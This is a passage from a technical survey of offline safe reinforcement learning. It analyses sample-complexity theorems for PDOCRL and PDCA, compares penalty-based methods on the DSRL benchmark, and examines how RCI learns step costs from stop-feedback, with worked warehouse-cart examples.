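Suppose that the class of density ratios contains that of an optimal policy π*, that the learner knows an upper bound C on this ratio, and that Slater's condition and all-policy realizability hold. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent records, PDOCRL returns a policy π̂ with

(1 − γ) J(π̂) ≥ (1 − γ) J(π*) − ε and (1 − γ) J_c(π̂) ≤ (1 − γ) b + ε,

where ε is of order C (1/φ + 1/(1 − γ)) √(log(K/δ)/n), and K grows with the number of functions and policies under consideration. Reward is nearly optimal, and cost is nearly within the budget. Because n appears under a square root, the number of records grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times the data. Doubling C also takes four times the data.

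The formula is more useful for such comparisons than for choosing a dataset size. With C = 10, φ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives an n of about 12 billion for an error of 0.01 per step (1 in total discounted cost), even without the constant factor and the logarithm. The bound covers the worst case and real problems may need far less data, but the theorem doesn't show how much less.

PDOCRL returns a random mixture of the policies from all its training rounds, drawing one at the start of each episode. The guarantee applies to the average over these draws, so some of the policies may far exceed the budget.

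The theorem also assumes that the cost signal is correct. Hong and colleagues state that the learner knows the cost function and that only the transitions are unknown. In both papers, each record consists of a state, an action and the next state, with no labels that could be wrong. Labelling errors therefore do not appear in ε, and the cart without a rear sensor could satisfy the theorem while incurring twice the permitted cost. Missing labels recreate the problem of the two worlds. Thousands of recorded trips through aisle B would make C finite, but if nobody recorded the collisions, the safe and the dangerous world would still produce the same log.

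### Buying exact feasibility with a stricter budget

"Nearly within the budget" permits a small violation. If the limit is strict, the learner can train with a lower budget b − η, so that a policy that exceeds it by at most η still costs no more than b. Hong and colleagues prove that this works for PDCA. With a suitable η, the returned policy stays fully within the original budget, its reward is still within order ε of the optimum, and the required number of records grows at the same rate as before. The same step works for PDOCRL if its assumptions hold at the stricter budget.

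The price depends on how much reward the last units of the budget were buying. The cart policies from the first section have returns of 80 (moderate, cost 10) and 50 (slow, cost 0), and the budget is 10. Every unit of margin forces the cart to drive slowly in another tenth of its episodes, which costs 3 points of return. Suppose that a log of n records leaves a possible excess of 4 collisions:

| Records | Possible excess | Training budget | Best possible return |
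|---|---|---|---|
| n | 4 | 6 | 68 |
| 4n | 2 | 8 | 74 |
| 16n | 1 | 9 | 77 |
| 64n | 0.5 | 9.5 | 78.5 |

The last column leaves out the learner's own shortfall in reward, which also shrinks as data accumulate.

Tightening the training budget requires slack, meaning that the log must support a policy whose cost is far enough below the original budget. In the cart example, the slow policy has a cost of 0, which leaves enough slack. If the most cautious policy that the log supports has a cost of 8, the training budget cannot go below 8, and a log with a possible excess of 4 is too small. Four times as many records would just suffice. If the most cautious policy costs exactly 10, no finite log is enough. To guarantee exact feasibility, Hong and colleagues reflect this need for slack in an added assumption that the class of density ratios also contains the ratio of an optimal policy for a budget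 well below the original one.

PDCA and PDOCRL both assume that a feasible policy exists, and they always return a policy, even when the slack is too small and the right output would be a refusal. The user has to choose η, and the theorems give only its order of magnitude, in terms of quantities such as C that are hard to know.

### What other theorems require

When Hong and colleagues published PDCA, the only earlier algorithm they knew of with a guarantee for this problem in large state spaces was by Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019). Hong and colleagues describe it as alternating between updating λ and running fitted Q-iteration, a standard way of learning values from a fixed dataset. Its data must cover all candidate policies, as well as sequences that switch between them at every step. It also needs Bellman completeness, which means that applying one step of lookahead (the immediate reward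 plus the discounted prediction for the next state) to any function in the learner's class must give a function in the same class. This requirement is awkward because adding a function to the class can break it.

PDCA replaces completeness with two milder conditions. The class must contain each policy's true value functions for reward and cost, and a second class must contain the density ratio of an optimal policy. PDCA adds the second condition because of a lower bound proved by Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021). According to Hong and colleagues, the bound shows that coverage and realizable value functions together are not enough for any algorithm to learn from a reasonable number of records. Assuming completeness is another way to avoid this bound. In the two-aisle example, the obstacle was an action missing from the data. Here, learning can fail even when the data cover every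 policy, because the learner has to generalise across a large state space.

A third way is to assume more about the environment. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known set of features. The value function of every policy is then linear in the same features, so a linear class automatically satisfies the conditions on Q.

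| Algorithm | Behaviour the data must cover | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Le, Voloshin and Yue | All candidate policies, and switches between them | Bellman completeness |
| PDCA | All candidate policies | Value functions of every policy, density ratio of an optimal one |
| Linear-MDP algorithm | An optimal policy | Rewards and transitions linear in known features |
| PDOCRL | An optimal policy | Value functions of every policy, density ratio of an optimal one |

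All four need on the order of 1/ε² records, but the factor multiplying 1/ε² differs. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, the bound for Le, Voloshin and Yue's algorithm contains 1/(1 − γ)¹⁰ and the one for PDCA contains 1/(1 − γ)⁴. At γ = 0.99, the first term is 10¹² times the second. PDOCRL is also easier to compute than PDCA, because it calls standard optimisation routines, whereas the theoretical version of PDCA has to solve a minimax problem over whole classes of functions, which is generally intractable.

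### PDOCRL in practice

Ko and colleagues tested PDOCRL with neural networks on eight simulated robot tasks from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. They trained it at three budgets with three random seeds each, and scaled cost so that 1 is the limit. PDOCRL was the only one of the eight methods compared whose average cost was within the limit on every task. Its mean cost over all tasks was the lowest, at 0.30, but its mean reward was also the lowest, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 and 1 are the task's lowest and highest reference rewards.

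Results varied widely around the mean. In one task a simulated car earned a reward of 0.80 at a cost of 0.11, but the four-legged robot earned almost no reward in either of its tasks, and the reward on one drone task was −0.26. On two other tasks the average costs were 0.86 and 0.84 with spreads of 0.82 and 1.01, so some runs probably exceeded the limit. A much simpler method, behaviour cloning on only the episodes that met the budget, earned a reward of 0.52 at a mean cost of 0.82, though it exceeded the limit on at least one task.

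Treating the policy as a separate unknown made a difference. A variant that first learned the weights and then extracted a policy from them had a mean reward of −0.22 and a mean cost of 1.96.

A theorem alone does not explain PDOCRL's low costs, because PDCA has one too. Hong and colleagues ran a neural-network version of PDCA on tasks from the same benchmark, and on four of them its cost was 2.3 to 3.5 times the limit. PDCA's theorem assumes that the data cover every candidate policy, and a log from a few trained controllers is unlikely to do that.

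## Penalty methods on the DSRL benchmark

The tasks on which PDCA exceeded its limit come from DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in 2023. All the practical methods below have results on it. Its labels are final, but they give the exact cost of every recorded step, so a wrong label cannot be the reason a policy exceeds the budget.

### How DSRL works

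DSRL has 38 tasks from three simulators. In the 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, small robots avoid obstacles on the way to a goal or walking robots keep to a speed limit. In the eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym, a ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" either runs between two boundaries or follows a circle without leaving a safe region. The other nine are driving tasks from MetaDrive.

For each task, Liu and colleagues trained agents online with seven safe-learning algorithms, varied the budget during training, and kept the episodes. They then plotted the episodes by total cost and total reward and deleted many from the crowded parts of the plot. This density filter left more than 75,000 episodes, from very cautious to very reckless. A hospital's log would probably be much less varied, because most of its physicians follow similar standards of care.

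A policy's normalised cost is its average cost per episode divided by the budget b, and DSRL counts the policy as safe if the result is at most 1. Normalised reward is scaled so that the lowest reference reward for the task is 0 and the highest is 1. Each method trains with three random seeds at three budgets, which are 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 elsewhere. Each resulting policy runs for 20 episodes.

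The published scores average over the three budgets, which can hide a violation. A policy with a constant cost of 15 has cost-to-budget ratios of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 at budgets of 10, 20 and 40. The average is 0.875, which is below 1, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the tightest budget by half. Any constant cost up to about 17 would pass.

### BCQ-Lagrangian

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) is an offline method without a safety constraint. It trains a generative model of the recorded actions, samples candidate actions from it for each state, adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest predicted return. BCQ-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and the multiplier λ, which DSRL updates with the damped rule of Stooke and colleagues.

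BCQ-Lagrangian is conservative only in that it proposes actions resembling recorded ones. It doesn't make the cost critic's estimates conservative, so if the critic underestimates the cost of a proposed action, λ can fall to zero, as it did for the offline cart. On the HalfCheetah speed-limit task, BCQ-Lagrangian earned a reward of 1.05, above the top reference value, but its cost was 18 times the permitted amount.

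Staying close to the data can also conflict with the budget. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a similar design that limits how far the policy may diverge from the behaviour policy. If half the recorded drivers speed at a given point on the road, a policy that matches the data also speeds there half the time. Deleting the unsafe episodes removes the conflict but also discards their useful parts. A cart may deliver boxes efficiently for 100 steps before it hits a shelf, and a good learner would combine those 100 steps with a safe ending from another episode.

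### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), the method that Xu and colleagues propose instead, has no explicit limit on divergence. It treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, in three steps:

1. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each recorded action into a short code, learns which actions are typical of each state. If an action's code is far from the typical ones, the action counts as unfamiliar, and training raises its predicted cost above the budget. Xu and colleagues aim for 1.5b.
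2. The reward critic learns from r + γ · 1[Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ b] · Q_r(s′, a′), averaged over the policy's actions a′. The bracket equals 1 if the predicted cost is within the budget and 0 otherwise, so an over-budget action contributes no future reward.
3. The policy maximises Q_r with the same bracket in front.

Zero is a pessimistic value here only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. They also tried the altered cost critic with an ordinary multiplier λ, but found it did not work well.

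In this invented example, the warehouse cart reaches a junction with a budget of 10 and four options, and the critic predicts every return correctly.

| Option | In the log? | Return | True cost | Predicted cost | After CPQ's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow turn | Yes | 50 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fast turn | Yes | 100 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Shortcut | No | 120 | 40 | 6 | 15 |
| Wide turn | No | 80 | 6 | 6 | 15 |

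Without the penalty, the learner takes the shortcut because it has the highest return and a predicted cost of only 6. Its true cost is four times the budget. With the penalty, the learner takes the slow turn, the only option with a predicted cost within the budget, so the cart stays safe and earns 50. The wide turn was also safe and would have earned 80, but the learner has no data that could distinguish it from the shortcut.

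Xu and colleagues note that the raised costs can also spread to recorded actions near the edge of the data. This happens because neural networks give similar predictions for similar actions. If the slow turn's predicted cost rose from 4 to 11, all four options would have a value of zero and the policy would have no reason to prefer any of them. The method can also make the opposite error and fail to penalize a dangerous action, either because the autoencoder mistakes it for a familiar one or because it is familiar and the critic underestimates its cost.

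CPQ's costs on DSRL ranged from far below the budget to far above it. On the MetaDrive tasks, it used 6% of the budget on average and earned less than the lowest reference reward. On one task in which a car must press buttons, its cost was 12.5 times the budget. Liu and colleagues attribute this variation to CPQ overestimating costs on some tasks and underestimating them on others.

### COptiDICE

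Lee, Paduraru and colleagues designed COptiDICE in 2022. Like PDOCRL, it searches for density ratios that give the recorded steps a high average reward and an acceptable average cost. It then imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by its ratio.

The method is conservative in two ways. It penalizes weights far from 1, which keeps the reweighted data close to the original. It also applies the budget to an upper bound on the average cost, which is the highest average possible if the true distribution differs slightly from the sample. For example, if collisions make up 5% of the weighted records in a small log, the bound might be 8%, and that higher figure would have to be within the budget.

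The upper bound accounts for sampling error in the average but not for error in the final imitation step, which fails in Ko and colleagues' one-step problem. The deployed policy can therefore have a higher cost than the one estimated from the reweighted records.

### The Constrained Decision Transformer

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which Liu designed with several of the same colleagues, is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It learns to predict the next recorded action from recent states and actions, the reward still to come in the episode, and the cost still to come. It has no critic or multiplier. At deployment, the user enters a desired return and a target cost, and the model produces the actions that followed such numbers in the data. One trained model can therefore work with many target costs.

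CDT's conservatism comes from imitation. It never searches for the action with the lowest predicted cost, so it avoids the bias towards underestimated costs. But it treats the cost budget as a target to match rather than an upper limit. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) identifies two resulting problems.

The requested return and cost may be incompatible. If a log contains fast episodes (return 100, cost 40) and moderate ones (return 80, cost 10), a request for a return of 100 at a cost of 10 matches no episode, and the model may match the requested return instead of the cost. The log may also contain few episodes whose cost is close to the budget, so the model has few examples to imitate where a small error causes a violation.

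Su and colleagues' method, B2R, deletes all episodes whose total cost exceeds the budget and raises the remaining-cost values in the others so that they start at the budget. For example, with a budget of 10, the remaining cost in an episode with a total cost of 4 originally falls from 4 to 0. B2R adds 6 at every step, so it falls from 10 to 6. The shifted value is an upper limit on the cost still to come, and every safe episode becomes an example for the budget that the user will enter. However, both the deletion and the shift depend on the budget, so a new budget requires new training. Su and colleagues report that B2R satisfied the constraint on 35 of the 38 tasks.

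### The original results

The table gives the average normalised reward and cost that Liu and colleagues reported in 2023. It includes BC-Safe, which is behaviour cloning on only the episodes that met the budget. The last column counts the tasks with a normalised cost of at most 1.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium: reward / cost | Bullet: reward / cost | MetaDrive: reward / cost | Tasks within the limit |
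|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 of 38 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 8 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 20 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 8 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 | 21 |

BC-Safe, the simplest method, met the limit most often. Liu and colleagues write that it stayed below the limit on every task, but their figures show seven exceptions, the worst at 3.4 times the limit. BC-Safe benefits from the density filter they used to build the data, which leaves plenty of safe episodes to copy. It would have much less to learn from in a log with few safe episodes.

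CDT had the best balance of reward and cost, but it exceeded the limit on 17 tasks. Researchers still use these early methods as baselines. For example, a fifteen-task comparison from 2026 includes CDT, CPQ and COptiDICE (see the section on certifying training data).

### O3SRL

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) returns to the multiplier but changes how the learner sets it. Its method, O3SRL, treats training as a game in which one side chooses a policy to maximise the value of

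r − λ(c − (1 − γ)b)

and the other side chooses λ to minimise it. As in the ordinary update, cost above the budget favours a high λ, because the value is then lowest, and cost below the budget favours λ = 0.

O3SRL allows only a few values of λ, usually five between 0 and 5, and gives each a probability. In each round it draws one, trains the policy for ten steps with the corresponding reward, and makes that λ less likely if the resulting value is high. Its conservatism comes from training the policy with TD3+BC, an offline method that adds behaviour cloning to ordinary value maximisation. The procedure doesn't need a separate off-policy evaluation in every round, but it still needs an estimate of the policy's value from fixed data, so an underestimated cost can make λ too low.

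The paper proves that an idealised version, which averages the policies from all rounds, approaches the solution of the game. The version in the experiments keeps only the last policy, so the theorem does not cover it.

At a budget of 5, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost met the limit on all eight Bullet tasks, but at least one of its runs exceeded it. In the task where a drone runs between two boundaries, the mean normalised cost over three seeds was 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs cannot be negative, two runs must have had almost no cost and the third a cost of about twice the budget.

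### Latent constraints and diffusion models

Other methods first learn which actions are both common in the data and low in cost, then maximize reward only among those. In *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) train an autoencoder on the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a low predicted future cost. Codes near zero then correspond to typical low-cost actions. A second network picks the code with the best predicted reward within a narrow range around zero. A narrower range makes the policy more cautious.

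This method, LSPC-O, met the limit on all 28 DSRL tasks in the paper. Koirala and colleagues left out ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including one on which every method in the original study had a cost at least 2.5 times the limit. On the two car-and-button tasks, LSPC-O was safe but earned slightly less than the lowest reference reward. Its training doesn't use the budget and is designed to favour low-cost actions in general, so a larger budget doesn't by itself lead to a higher reward.

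*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces DRCORL, which trains a diffusion model to imitate the behaviour policy. A diffusion model generates actions by gradually removing noise, which is slow, so DRCORL trains a simpler policy and uses the diffusion model only to pull it towards recorded behaviour. DRCORL also trains several cost critics and adds a multiple of their disagreement to their average prediction. The next update reduces cost if this estimate is well above the budget and increases reward if it is well below. In between, DRCORL combines the two updates after removing the parts that conflict.

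Guo and colleagues prove a bound on the cost of the resulting policy:

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(behaviour policy) + (c_max + γA) √(2ε) / (1 − γ)²,

where c_max is the highest cost of a step, ε limits the divergence between the two policies and A measures how much more the recorded actions would cost than the new policy's. They read this as a guarantee that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one, but the last term can be enormous. With c_max = 1, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and A = 0, it is about 1,414, while no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. And even with ε = 0, the bound only promises the cost of the behaviour policy, which may itself exceed the budget.

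In Guo and colleagues' experiments, DRCORL met a budget of 10 on four speed-limit tasks, with a mean reward of 0.79 and a mean normalised cost of about 0.5. The O3SRL paper reports a mean reward of 0.67 and a cost of 0.07 on the same tasks at the same budget. The costs are not quite comparable, because Guo and colleagues subtract the dataset's minimum cost before dividing by the budget, which can only lower the result. They ran CDT with its default settings, without tuning, and it exceeded the limit on all four tasks, although it had met the limit on all four at DSRL's budgets of 20, 40 and 80.

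### What a tighter budget costs

The eight Bullet tasks allow a broader comparison, because several methods have results there under DSRL's standard protocol, at a budget of 5, or both. The table also includes FISOR, a diffusion-based method that aims for no violations at all. (Methods with that aim face a further problem when the log contains no violations, which a later section takes up.)

| Method | Budgets 10, 20, 40: reward / cost | Tasks within the limit | Budget 5: reward / cost | Tasks within the limit |
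|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.52 / 0.82 | 6 of 8 | 0.46 / 2.03 | 1 of 8 |
| CPQ | 0.33 / 1.12 | 4 | 0.30 / 0.83 | 5 |
| COptiDICE | 0.55 / 2.55 | 2 | 0.55 / 8.80 | 1 |
| CDT | 0.68 / 1.04 | 5 | 0.61 / 2.07 | 2 |
| FISOR | 0.39 / 0.03 | 8 | 0.37 / 0.54 | 6 |
| LSPC-O | 0.54 / 0.20 | 8 | – | – |
| O3SRL | – | – | 0.51 / 0.16 | 8 |

BC-Safe drops from six tasks to one. A smaller budget leaves fewer episodes to imitate, and an imperfect copy of an episode with a cost of 4 can easily have a cost of 6.

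COptiDICE's policies seem to have behaved the same whatever the cost budget. In the task where a car drives in a circle, their reward was 0.49 under both protocols. A constant cost of 54 per episode would explain both normalised costs in that task (3.14 and 10.82), and a constant cost of about 87 would explain both in the ant's circle task. The upper bound on cost that COptiDICE uses in training had little visible effect on how the policies behaved.

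O3SRL does respond to the budget. The next table shows its reward and normalised cost on the four tasks for which the paper reports results at three budgets.

| Task | b = 40 | b = 20 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 0.53 / 0.71 | 0.26 / 0.06 | 0.25 / 0.00 |
| Drone, run | 0.38 / 0.44 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.32 / 0.68 |
| Ball, circle | 0.76 / 0.64 | 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 0.06 |
| Drone, circle | 0.65 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.36 | 0.49 / 0.23 |

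On average, tightening the budget from 40 to 5 lowered the reward from 0.58 to 0.42. Much of that drop comes from the ball's run task, where the reward at b = 40 is misleading. The cost there had a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 1.24, so one of the three runs must have had a cost of about twice the budget while the other two had almost none. The spread in reward is consistent with the high-cost run earning most of the extra reward. Over the other three tasks, the reward fell by about a fifth, from 0.60 to 0.48.

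On the drone's circle task, reward fell as the cost limit tightened. With λ fixed at zero, the drone earned a reward of 0.90 at a cost of about 91 per episode. O3SRL earned 0.65 at a cost of 34 when the budget was 40, and 0.49 at a cost of about 1 when the budget was 5. At the budget of 5, the policy lost more reward than necessary, since it left almost four units of cost unused. But a learner that cannot check its cost estimates needs some margin.

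### Choosing hyperparameters without a simulator

The scores above come from running each finished policy in the simulator. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but researchers also use such runs to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. That choice then relies on feedback from new trials, which is not available in a true offline setting.

O3SRL's results show how much the settings matter. On the drone's circle task at a budget of 5, the highest available λ had this effect:

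| Highest λ | Reward | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 13.32 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

Changing λ every 100 policy training steps, instead of every 10, raised the cost to 4.9 times the limit. Based on its simulator runs, the paper recommends capping λ at 5 and changing it every 10 steps. Testing a cap of 2 on a real drone would have taken 60 flights (20 for each of three policies), with a cost of about 67 per flight, or roughly 4,000 in total.

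O3SRL selects λ from the log during training, but users must still choose the range and spacing of the candidate values. At a budget of 40, replacing evenly spaced values with a set that has more low ones raised the reward on the same drone task from 0.45 to 0.65. Among the other methods, CPQ needs a threshold for unfamiliar actions, CDT a target return, LSPC-O a range for its codes, and DRCORL a weight for the disagreement between its critics.

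One way to avoid new trials is to fix the settings in a simulator and apply them unchanged to the real log. Liu and colleagues used a single set for CDT on all tasks, and Xu and colleagues used the factor of 1.5 throughout. But settings that work in one environment may fail in a similar one. Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym define their circle tasks almost identically, yet many methods that stayed within the limit in Bullet-Safety-Gym exceeded it in Safety-Gymnasium. Liu and colleagues suggest that Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps explain this.

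The alternative is to estimate each candidate's cost from the log by off-policy evaluation and keep only those whose estimates meet the budget (the section on insulin dosing and sepsis examines this kind of evaluation). Trying many candidates makes this unreliable. Suppose the budget is 20 and ten candidate policies all have a true cost of 25. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5, any one policy has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the budget, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten will.

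A safety margin of two standard deviations, accepting only estimates of 10 or less, reduces that 82% to about 1%. It also rejects most good policies. A policy with a true cost of 15, well within the budget, would pass only 16% of the time.

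## Learning from stop signals that cannot be revisited

DSRL gives the exact cost of every step, but many real logs contain much less. When a safety driver takes over or a program halts a robot arm, the log records where the run ended but usually not which earlier move caused the trouble. This kind of label is called stop-feedback. Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI), the method of Gelo and colleagues, learns from stop-feedback in a fixed dataset. The methods of Chirra and colleagues and of Low and colleagues instead request new labels during training.

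### From one label to a cost for every step

RCI works in three stages:

1. A monitor marks the first unsafe step of each recorded episode, and RCI cuts the episode off there. A stopped episode has a total cost of 1 and any other episode a total cost of 0.
2. A sequence model, a neural network that reads the steps in order, predicts the episode's total cost after each step. The change in the prediction at a step becomes the cost of that step. The last step also receives the difference between the label and the final prediction.
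3. A constrained offline method trains a policy on these step costs. Gelo and colleagues use BCQ-Lagrangian, but other methods would fit.

Since an episode's total cost cannot exceed 1, a policy's expected total cost (with γ = 1) is the probability that the monitor would stop it. A budget of 0.1 therefore allows violations in at most 10% of episodes. The labels do not reflect severity, so brushing a shelf has the same cost as knocking it over.

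Suppose the warehouse cart makes a four-step trip that ends in a collision, and the network's predictions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9.

| Step | Prediction | Cost if the label is 1 | Cost if the label is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the aisle | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Speeds up | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cuts the corner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hits the shelf | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Total | | 1 | 0 |

The correct label assigns half the cost to cutting the corner, where the original label assigned none. This gives the cost critic a signal to learn from before the collision.

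The last column shows what happens if the monitor missed the collision and recorded the trip as safe. The network may still predict 0.9, because similar trips ended badly. But RCI makes the total match the label whether or not the label is correct, so it gives the collision a cost of −0.8.

Gelo and colleagues write that, with perfect predictions, each step's cost equals how much the step raised the probability of a violation. This requires accurate predictions partway through an episode, but their training loss compares only the final prediction with the label. A network could also fit some labels by counting steps, because RCI ends unsafe episodes early.

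Gelo and colleagues also caution that the step costs reflect correlation rather than causation. RCI can therefore assign a cost to the harmless doorway, as RLSF does, but when a trip ends safely, a negative cost later in the episode cancels it.

### Testing the invariance theorem

Gelo and colleagues prove that redistribution leaves the constrained problem unchanged if the step costs of every episode add up to its label. Every policy then has the same expected total cost before and after redistribution, so the same policies are feasible, the same one is optimal, and the Lagrangian has the same solution. In the proof, the changes in the prediction add up to the final prediction, and the correction at the last step turns that sum into the label. This holds for any predictions, including random numbers.

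The result depends on undiscounted sums, although the paper defines cost with a discount factor below 1 and uses one in training. With γ = 0.9, the collision trip costs 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 before redistribution and

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.729 × 0.2 ≈ 0.83

afterwards, because redistribution moves cost to earlier steps. A policy that always made this trip would meet a budget of 0.8 before redistribution and exceed it afterwards. The version with a label of 0 now costs 0.10 instead of 0.

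Another problem arises even with γ = 1 and perfect predictions. The proof assumes that a step's cost depends only on the state and action, but RCI calculates it from the episode's history. Suppose the cart chooses a lane at the start of each trip. The left lane leads to a blocked corner on 80% of trips, and the right lane does on 20%. Every trip that reaches the corner ends in a collision there, and every other trip reaches a clear bay.

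| | Left lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|
| Step cost of choosing the lane | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Step cost at the corner | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Step cost at the bay | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| True expected cost | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Critic's estimate | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The costs of each trip add up to its label. But an ordinary cost critic takes only the current state and action as input, so its estimate at the corner cannot depend on which lane the cart took. If the log contains both lanes equally often, the critic learns an average cost of 0.32 for the corner and −0.32 for the bay. Its estimate for the right lane is then 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.32 − 0.8 × 0.32, or about 0.01. With a budget of 0.1, the right lane appears feasible although its true cost is twice the budget. A critic trained on the original labels, which put a cost of 1 on the corner whichever lane led there, would have estimated the cost correctly. A critic that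 also took the history as input could avoid the error.

The theorem also does not cover estimation from a log, because it concerns exact expectations over the episodes a policy would produce. If the log has no trips through aisle B, redistribution cannot add them. The theorem does not bound the cost critic's error either, which was large for BCQ-Lagrangian on several DSRL tasks even with exact labels.

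RCI also updates λ by comparing the budget with recorded costs, which the learned policy cannot change. If the monitor stopped 60% of the logged episodes, the average cost per episode is about 0.6. λ then keeps rising at a budget of 0.3 and falls to zero at a budget of 0.7, regardless of how safe the learned policy is. The budget therefore determines whether λ rises or falls, and how fast, but does not limit the learned policy.

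### Results in driving and reaching

Gelo and colleagues tested RCI in two simulators, with 5,000 recorded episodes for each. In HighwayEnv, a car drives through motorway traffic, and a step is unsafe if the car comes within a set distance of another vehicle. In Safe-FetchReach, a robot arm moves to a target and must stay out of a spherical hazard region. The recorded controllers had learned to maximise reward without regard for safety, and half the episodes in the main driving dataset came from random actions. A program with access to the true positions issued every stop signal.

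The three baselines used the same policy-training method as RCI. Reward-Only ignored cost, and Sparse kept the whole cost at the stopping point. Hazard used a classifier that added the probability that a step belonged to an unsafe episode to the probability that it was the stopping point.

RCI had fewer violations than the baselines in both simulators. Gelo and colleagues report a "roughly fivefold" reduction, but they do not say which baseline they used for that comparison, and they show the violation rates only in bar charts. A fivefold reduction could be from 50% of episodes to 10%, or from 5% to 1%, so the ratio alone does not show whether the policies met a budget.

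Maps of the learned cost critics on the highway suggest why RCI did better. The Sparse critic predicted almost no cost until the car was about to violate the limit, whereas RCI's predictions rose gradually as the car approached other vehicles, which gives a policy time to react. RCI also reduced violations when the dataset came entirely from the trained controllers or entirely from random driving.

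On the highway, the difference in return between RCI and the unconstrained baseline was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). With only five runs per method, this is weak evidence that enforcing safety did not reduce return. Given the same spread between runs, the difference would have needed to be about 2.3 times as large to reach significance.

The violation rates are hard to transfer to a real log because of how the policies were selected. For each method, Gelo and colleagues trained three policies at each of five budgets and evaluated "the lowest-violation policy" in 1,000 new episodes with ground-truth safety labels. They give no rule for finding this policy from the log, so they probably used the simulator to select it too. The comparison between methods is fair because each had the same 15 attempts.

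It is unclear what budgets Gelo and colleagues used. They set them at the 10th to 50th percentiles of episode cost in the dataset. Each episode's cost is either 0 or 1, so without interpolation the percentiles must also be 0 or 1, and a budget of 1 permits everything. Yet the paper shows the robot arm behaving in three different ways at three budgets. Either the percentiles come from some other cost, or something besides the budget caused the differences.

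### Shifted and flipped labels

Gelo and colleagues also damaged the highway labels, keeping the budget they had chosen with clean labels. In one test they moved each stop by up to 15 steps in either direction, and in another they flipped the labels of a random 20% of episodes. The damage changed the violation rates of Sparse and Hazard more than it changed RCI's.

Moving a stop should affect RCI less than it affects Sparse. RCI cuts the episode at a different point, but the episode's label is still 1, so the network's training target stays the same. In Sparse, the whole cost moves to the wrong step.

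Flipping labels does more damage because it changes the total. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, a network that fits them well predicts 0.2 + 0.6p when the true probability is p. The four predictions for the cart's trip become 0.26, 0.38, 0.68 and 0.74. They still rise most when the cart cuts the corner, so the network has smoothed out much of the noise. But if this trip's label is wrong, the correction at the last step subtracts 0.74 and restores the error. Gelo and colleagues attribute RCI's robustness to smoothing, but the correction that their theorem requires works against that smoothing.

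The "adversarial" labels are flipped at random, which affects safe and unsafe episodes alike. A monitor that consistently misses one kind of collision would be a harder test.

### When people do the stopping

Gelo and colleagues conclude that stop-feedback carries enough information for safe offline learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), however, recommends emergency stops only as a supplement to other feedback, because they are infrequent and provide little information. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons between episodes leave strictly less uncertainty about a reward function than stops do, since a stop compares an episode only with its own beginning.

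These objections concern learning what the agent should achieve. RCI has an easier task because the log already contains the rewards and every episode has a label, whether the monitor stopped it or not. But its conclusion depends on a monitor that watches everything and stops exactly at the first violation.

Human supervisors are less exact. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model a supervisor who stops an agent in state s with probability

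P(stop) = 1 − exp(−α × expected discounted future cost from s),

where α and the supervisor's own discount factor describe how cautious the person is. Suppose the supervisor expects a single collision five steps from now, with a cost of 1, and α = 1. A supervisor with a discount factor of 0.9 stops the cart at this point 45% of the time, and one with a factor of 0.7 stops it 15% of the time.

Poletti and colleagues asked 100 volunteers to watch nine recorded episodes of a simulated robot and say whether and when they would stop it. Stopping times for the same episode varied widely. In three of the four plotted episodes, the model came close to the median time, though different episodes needed different discount factors.

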